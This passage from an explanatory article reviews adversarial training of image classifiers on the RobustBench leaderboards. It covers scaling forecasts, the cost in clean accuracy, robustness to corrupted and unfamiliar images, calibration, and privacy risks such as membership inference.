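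Pang and colleagues studied such settings in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They noticed that papers with similar methods used different values for settings like weight decay, so differences in their scores could come from the settings rather than the methods. With well-chosen settings, their WideResNet-34-20 reached 54.39%, about a point above Rice and colleagues' network of the same size. Gowal and colleagues later reached 56.82% with a network of that size, also without extra data.

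### Why the leaderboard cannot assign credit

The leaderboard records how robust a finished network is, but it can't show why, because most entries differ from earlier ones in several ways at once.

TRADES scores nine points above Madry and colleagues' 2018 entry on the same architecture, but most of that gain probably came from better training settings rather than its new loss. Gowal and colleagues got 51.18% from that architecture with plain adversarial training, already seven points above the 2018 score. When they changed only the loss, on a slightly smaller network, the gain was 1.1 points.

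Gowal and colleagues' own lead over Carmon and colleagues splits similarly into two parts. On Carmon's architecture, they reached 62.76%, about three points above Carmon's 59.53%, and a larger network added another three. The first three points reflect the combined effect of several changes, including weight averaging, SiLU and a new selection of extra images.

Techniques interact, so even careful one-at-a-time tests don't give each one a fixed value. Gowal and colleagues tried three elaborate kinds of data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and all three lowered robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues then found that augmentation helps when combined with weight averaging. With MixUp, which blends pairs of images, weight averaging added up to 5.79 points, compared with 1.41 in the table above, and there is no single correct way to divide that gain between the two techniques.

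### How far scaling can go

To find out how much further this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, and fitted formulas to the results. For generated images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. To turn loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which puts the ceiling at 89.8%.

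With these exponents, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both takes over 350 times the computation. Each step of adversarial training already takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, because it includes a ten-step PGD attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching about 90% would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors. Their record network took a little over 10^21 operations.

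I trust the general shape of this forecast more than its exact ceiling. A second formula they fitted has 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same straight line converts to a ceiling of 86.8%. Both formulas extrapolate far beyond any network trained in the study. They also describe only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could follow a different curve.

### Images that people also misread

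A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unmodified versions.

They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

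On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 points lower than for the unmodified versions. If they classified all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

This is a problem for the benchmark because its budget of 8/255 is supposed to leave the true label unchanged. The numbers are rough, since three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and people misread some of these tiny pictures even before the attack. Deleting the 727 images from the test wouldn't work well, because the attack makes different changes for each network, so different images may become invalid.

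In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues found large differences between how robust networks and people classify images. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet models disagreed. One model might favor "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

Each of the four models matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures made to target it. The average had to be about 50%, because the two models compared on each picture give opposite answers and each human choice matches exactly one of them. One model could still have done well at the expense of the others, but none did. The majority view of the other participants was a much better predictor, matching a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

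The results for 17 other RobustBench models are easier to interpret, since nobody designed the pictures to make them disagree. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robustness and agreement with people. This is compatible with the earlier study, because adversarial training controls how a network responds to images very close to natural photographs, and these pictures were not limited to such images.

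### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified images, as it did for Madry and colleagues. TRADES lowers this accuracy a little further, from 84.85% to 82.74% in Gowal and colleagues' comparison.

Training on more images reduces this loss of clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that extra data clearly helps both clean and robust accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, extra data raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 85.29% to 91.10%. Since 2019, each new record in the first table has improved on both measures.

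On the ℓ2 leaderboard, one robust network has a clean accuracy of 95.74%, almost a percentage point above RobustBench's network with standard training. But that standard network is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that networks can be made robust without losing clean accuracy. Bunzel gives 96.0% for an ordinary network of the same architecture, and 99.50% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

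Bunzel measured the gap for 186 robust models in July 2026. The fairest comparison is with ordinary networks of the same architecture, but published figures exist for only about half of the models. For most of the others, Bunzel used a similar architecture.

| Board | Mean clean accuracy | Mean shortfall, same or similar architecture | Mean shortfall, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
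| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |

These averages include many old entries, so they overstate how much clean accuracy someone choosing a robust model today would lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models average 93.65% clean accuracy. But many robust models were trained on extra images that the ordinary networks didn't have, so the loss could be larger if both used the same data. On both CIFAR-10 boards, every robust model with an exact match among the ordinary networks has lower clean accuracy than that match, by at least 2.18 points for ℓ∞ and 0.84 for ℓ2.

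Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine two networks. MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry, mixes the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate one. It has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' single network. It therefore gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but it requires running a second network on every image.

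## What else changes in a robust model

Lower clean accuracy is the best-known side effect of adversarial training, but robust networks differ from ordinary ones in other ways. In 2021, Croce and colleagues used the Model Zoo to compare several properties, including how well the networks handle corrupted images, how closely their confidence matches their accuracy, and how much they reveal about their training data.

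These comparisons show correlations, but they don't establish what causes them. The robust networks differ in training data, size and method, and the comparisons mostly use a single standard network as the baseline, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without extra data. If a much larger robust network trained with 500,000 added photographs does better, the reason may be its size or the extra data rather than adversarial training.

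### Corrupted images

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained against small adversarial changes also score higher than the standard network on common corruptions. The score is an average over all types of corruption, so these networks may still do worse on some types.

| Model | Training | Extra data | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | no | 73.46% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | no | 76.37% |
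| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | yes | 81.84% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ∞ | yes | 82.82% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ2 | no | 84.90% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ2 | yes | 87.68% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ2 | yes | 88.23% |
| AugMix | corruption-specific | no | 89.09% |

Much of the ℓ∞ advantage appears only with the extra data. Without it, Gowal and colleagues' ℓ∞ network is only three points above the standard one, despite being far larger. The ℓ2 result is more convincing because the lead is 11 points even without extra data. But a smaller network trained with AugMix, which uses mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, does better than all of them without adversarial training.

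On ImageNet, the one ℓ∞ model on the corruption leaderboard is less accurate on corrupted images than the standard network, at 34.60% against 38.12%. Its clean accuracy is also lower, at 68.46% against 76.52%. Both networks keep about half of their clean accuracy, so the robust one seems no more sensitive to corruption than the other. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models and also reports a tradeoff, within a given architecture, between resisting attacks and coping with natural changes to images.

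### New images and new attacks

Croce and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.1, which is a newly collected test set, and on CINIC-10, which has images of the same classes from another source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher clean and robust accuracy on these sets.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *OODRobustBench*. They collected 187 published robust models, trained 519 more, and tested them on 23 kinds of changed images and with six attacks that most of the networks had not been trained against. They used an attack about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, which would have taken too long. On the project's website, Li and colleagues argue that RobustBench's trend was based on too narrow a sample to support predictions, since it came from three kinds of changed images and 39 networks of similar design.

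The trend held in the larger sample. For most kinds of changed images, a straight line through the models' scores explained over 90% of the variation in robust accuracy. But the models scored much lower on the changed images than on the original test images.

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in robust accuracy, changed images | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
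| Average drop in robust accuracy, unseen attacks | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |
| Predicted ceiling, changed images | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Predicted ceiling, unseen attacks | 52% | 35% | 52% |

The ceilings are what the fitted lines predict for a model with 100% robust accuracy on the original test. No existing model is close to that, so these are long extrapolations.

Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the original test brings diminishing returns, because more robust models lose more points when the images change. That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in points rather than as a proportion. Wang and colleagues' network fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and a much weaker one fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The stronger network lost more points but kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy (63% against 58%), and it was still far more robust.

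Some models were far off the trend. Gaussian noise reduced the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models by nine points on average, but one entry, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, lost 46 points. The trend was also weak for fog and changes of contrast. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain on the original test came with a gain of only about one point on images with fog.

Robust accuracy on the usual test was a good guide to robust accuracy against unseen attacks that used a larger budget, or ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ changes. It predicted almost nothing about robustness to StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks of a different kind.

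Corruption training doesn't protect against adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues tested two leading methods from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard and measured robust accuracies of 1.0% and 0.1%.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images to which it gives 80% confidence, it should get about 80% right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts images into bins by confidence:

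error = sum over bins of [ share of images in bin × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin| ]

Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.6 to 60% of the images and classifies 90% of them correctly. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the rest and classifies 95% of them correctly. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20%. The network is underconfident because its accuracy is higher than its confidence.

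Temperature rescaling is a simple repair that divides all the logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With logits (5, 3, 1), the top class has a probability of 0.87. Setting T = 0.5 changes the logits to (10, 6, 2) and raises that probability to 0.98, while T = 2 lowers it to 0.67. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

Croce and colleagues found an average calibration error of 21% for the ℓ∞ models, compared with 4% for the standard network. For most robust models the best softmax temperature was below 1, which means they were underconfident. Rescaling with that temperature closed much but not all of the gap. Most ℓ2 models were underconfident too, although one had an error of only 1.41%, lower than the standard network's.

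The largest calibration error, 70%, came from a network by Pang and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 85%. Its average confidence was therefore only about 15%, close to the 10% of a uniform guess among ten classes. The network's design probably contributed more to this than adversarial training did. It rescales its features and final-layer weights to a fixed length, which limits how far apart the logits can be. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, trained the same architecture without adversarial training, and its confidence was also unusually low.

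Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same architecture, which is a better baseline than a single standard network. Their title suggests that robust models are better calibrated, whereas Croce and colleagues report worse calibration, but the two papers mostly measure different things. Grabinski's group defines overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers only.

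A network can be less overconfident when it is wrong than another network and still be worse calibrated. For example, two networks might each be right 90% of the time, with one always reporting 95% confidence and the other always reporting 50%. The second is less confident in its mistakes, but its calibration error is 40%, compared with 5% for the first. Robust models resemble the second network. Grabinski and colleagues themselves note that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean images.

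One of their figures seems to contradict RobustBench. They report an average calibration error of 19% for robust CIFAR-10 models, close to Croce and colleagues' result, but 67% for non-robust ones. The 67% can't be an ordinary calibration error. Most of the non-robust models are very confident and right about 95% of the time, so their confidence can exceed their accuracy by only about five points.

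Low confidence is useful if it falls on the images a network misclassifies. A common measure of this is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On clean images, Grabinski and colleagues found 0.93 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 0.88 for Carmon and colleagues' robust version, so the robust network's confidence is a slightly worse guide to whether its answer is correct. Under a PGD attack the order reverses, because ordinary networks become very confident in their wrong answers.

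Underconfidence persists in newer models. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, used a signed calibration error, which distinguishes underconfidence from overconfidence, and found 21 of 23 RobustBench models underconfident on clean images. Wang and colleagues' large 2023 network had a calibration error of 27%, so higher robust accuracy has not eliminated the problem.

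Ledda and colleagues also offer an explanation, for the case of two classes. Let z be the true probability of the first class for some ambiguous image, and let β be how far an attacker can shift the network's probability. Ordinary training does best when the network reports z. Adversarial training does best when it reports

z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the best answer is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74. The network is less confident because training penalizes it for what its answer becomes after the attack. The proof assumes that training reaches a stable balance between attacker and network. Real training may not, but the proof correctly predicts the direction of the error.

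*Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that calibration error on adversarial examples rises quickly late in adversarial training, even though this training makes the network less overconfident on clean images.

### Unfamiliar images

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of its ten classes even when the picture shows a house number. Ideally its confidence would be low for such pictures, so that a threshold could filter them out. Croce and colleagues tested this ability, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, with CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers, and pictures of textures. They used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated these from CIFAR-10 images.

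ℓ∞ models were generally worse at this than the standard network. Extra data can help an ordinary network recognize unfamiliar images, but it brought no similar improvement to robust ones. ℓ2 models did about as well as the standard network. A model by Augustin and colleagues did better, but they had trained it for OOD detection as well as robustness. The weakness is therefore not an unavoidable result of adversarial training.

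Ledda and colleagues found that the newer ℓ∞ models are uneven at detecting unfamiliar images. They tested six robust WideResNets, scoring each image by the spread of the predicted probabilities instead of the top confidence. On ten CIFAR-100 classes of unfamiliar animals and objects, all six had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84. On handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, and most of the networks did worse than on the CIFAR-100 classes.

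An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image to make the network more confident about it. With a budget of 8/255, this lowered the AUROC on the CIFAR-100 classes to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks. The sixth, by Xu and colleagues, had the best score on both sets before the attack, but its AUROC fell to 0.35, which means it was usually more confident about the altered images than about real CIFAR-10 images.

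### Membership inference

Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on. An attacker can use this to work out whether an image was in the training set, which could matter if, for example, the images came from one hospital's patients. The simplest test is to pick a confidence threshold and guess that every image above it was in the training set. If half the images tested were in the training set, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

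An even cruder test ignores confidence and labels an image a "member" whenever the network classifies it correctly. Its accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) gives the example of a robust CIFAR-10 network with 99% training accuracy and 87% test accuracy. The test would be right 56% of the time on that network, compared with 52.5% on an ordinary network with 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy.

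With more refined tests, Song and colleagues found that all six robust training methods they tried increased the risk that an attacker could tell whether an image was in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's advantage over random guessing was up to 3.5 times as large for robust networks as for ordinary ones. Robust training pushes the network to be stable around each training image, so those images influence it more than usual.

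Two years later, Croce and colleagues got a more mixed result. They applied the threshold method from Song and Mittal (2020), *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, to attacked versions of the images, which reveal more than clean ones. Leakage varied widely between robust models, and some leaked less than the standard network. Leakage was not strongly linked to robust accuracy, but it followed the gap between training and test accuracy so closely that using confidence added little to the crude test.

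The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues tested early robust networks with large gaps, while many later teams used early stopping or other methods to reduce overfitting. The higher risk seems to come from the overfitting common in adversarial training, rather than from robustness itself.

A threshold test is weak by current standards, however. A stronger test, LiRA, trains many "shadow" networks, some with the image and some without it. It then compares how likely the target network's loss would be in each group, as *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) explains. This corrects for some images being easy whether or not a network has trained on them. In CIFAR-10 tests for *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), LiRA clearly beat a plain loss threshold, which could identify hardly any training images with confidence.

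Some robust models that leaked little in 2021 might therefore leak more under LiRA. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA loses much of its advantage on networks well protected against overfitting, so the size of the gap probably still matters. Settling the question for robust models would take a lot of compute, because the CIFAR-10 comparison used 256 shadow networks and adversarial training would make each one much slower to train.

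*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, July 2026) found a more direct conflict between privacy and robustness, but for a different attack. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the people in a face-recognition network's training set look like. Across several defenses against model inversion, networks that leaked less were also easier to fool with adversarial examples, and a straight-line fit explained 95% of the variation. When Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training to make a network less robust, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

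Their explanation is that robust networks rely on features people can see, which are also the features an attacker needs to reconstruct a recognizable face. Reconstruction depends little on whether the network has memorized individual images. When Torp and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize, the reconstructions failed. Yet anyone who knew the shuffled labels could infer membership almost perfectly, because the network's accuracy was 99.6% on training images and 0.1% on test images. A robust network could therefore resist membership inference and still expose what its classes look like. It is uncertain how much the RobustBench models expose in this way, because these experiments used face-recognition networks and mostly lowered robustness instead of raising it.

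### Classes, smoothness and transfer

A single robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In Croce and colleagues' analysis, ℓ∞ models, but not ℓ2 models, did especially badly on deer. More robust models had smaller differences relative to their average, measured as the standard deviation across classes divided by the mean. Part of that improvement comes from the higher mean alone. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while the mean rises from 45% to 65%, the ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.23. The training method also matters, since MART produced larger differences than other methods with similar robust accuracy.

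Robust networks are also smoother: their output changes less when the input changes slightly. For each of 256 images, Croce and colleagues searched within the ℓ∞ budget for the two versions of the image with the largest difference in output relative to their difference in input. Among networks with the same architecture, the standard one was the least smooth at every layer. This measure depends on the scale of the outputs, so they repeated it with all outputs scaled to the same length. The robust networks then looked much more alike.

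Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Croce and colleagues tested this with PGD and a simpler one-step attack, and found that examples transferred well between ordinary networks and between robust ones. Transfer was weakest from robust networks to ordinary ones. An attacker who can't see inside the target should therefore make the examples on a network trained in a similar way. The transfer attack on Kang and colleagues' defense used this approach.
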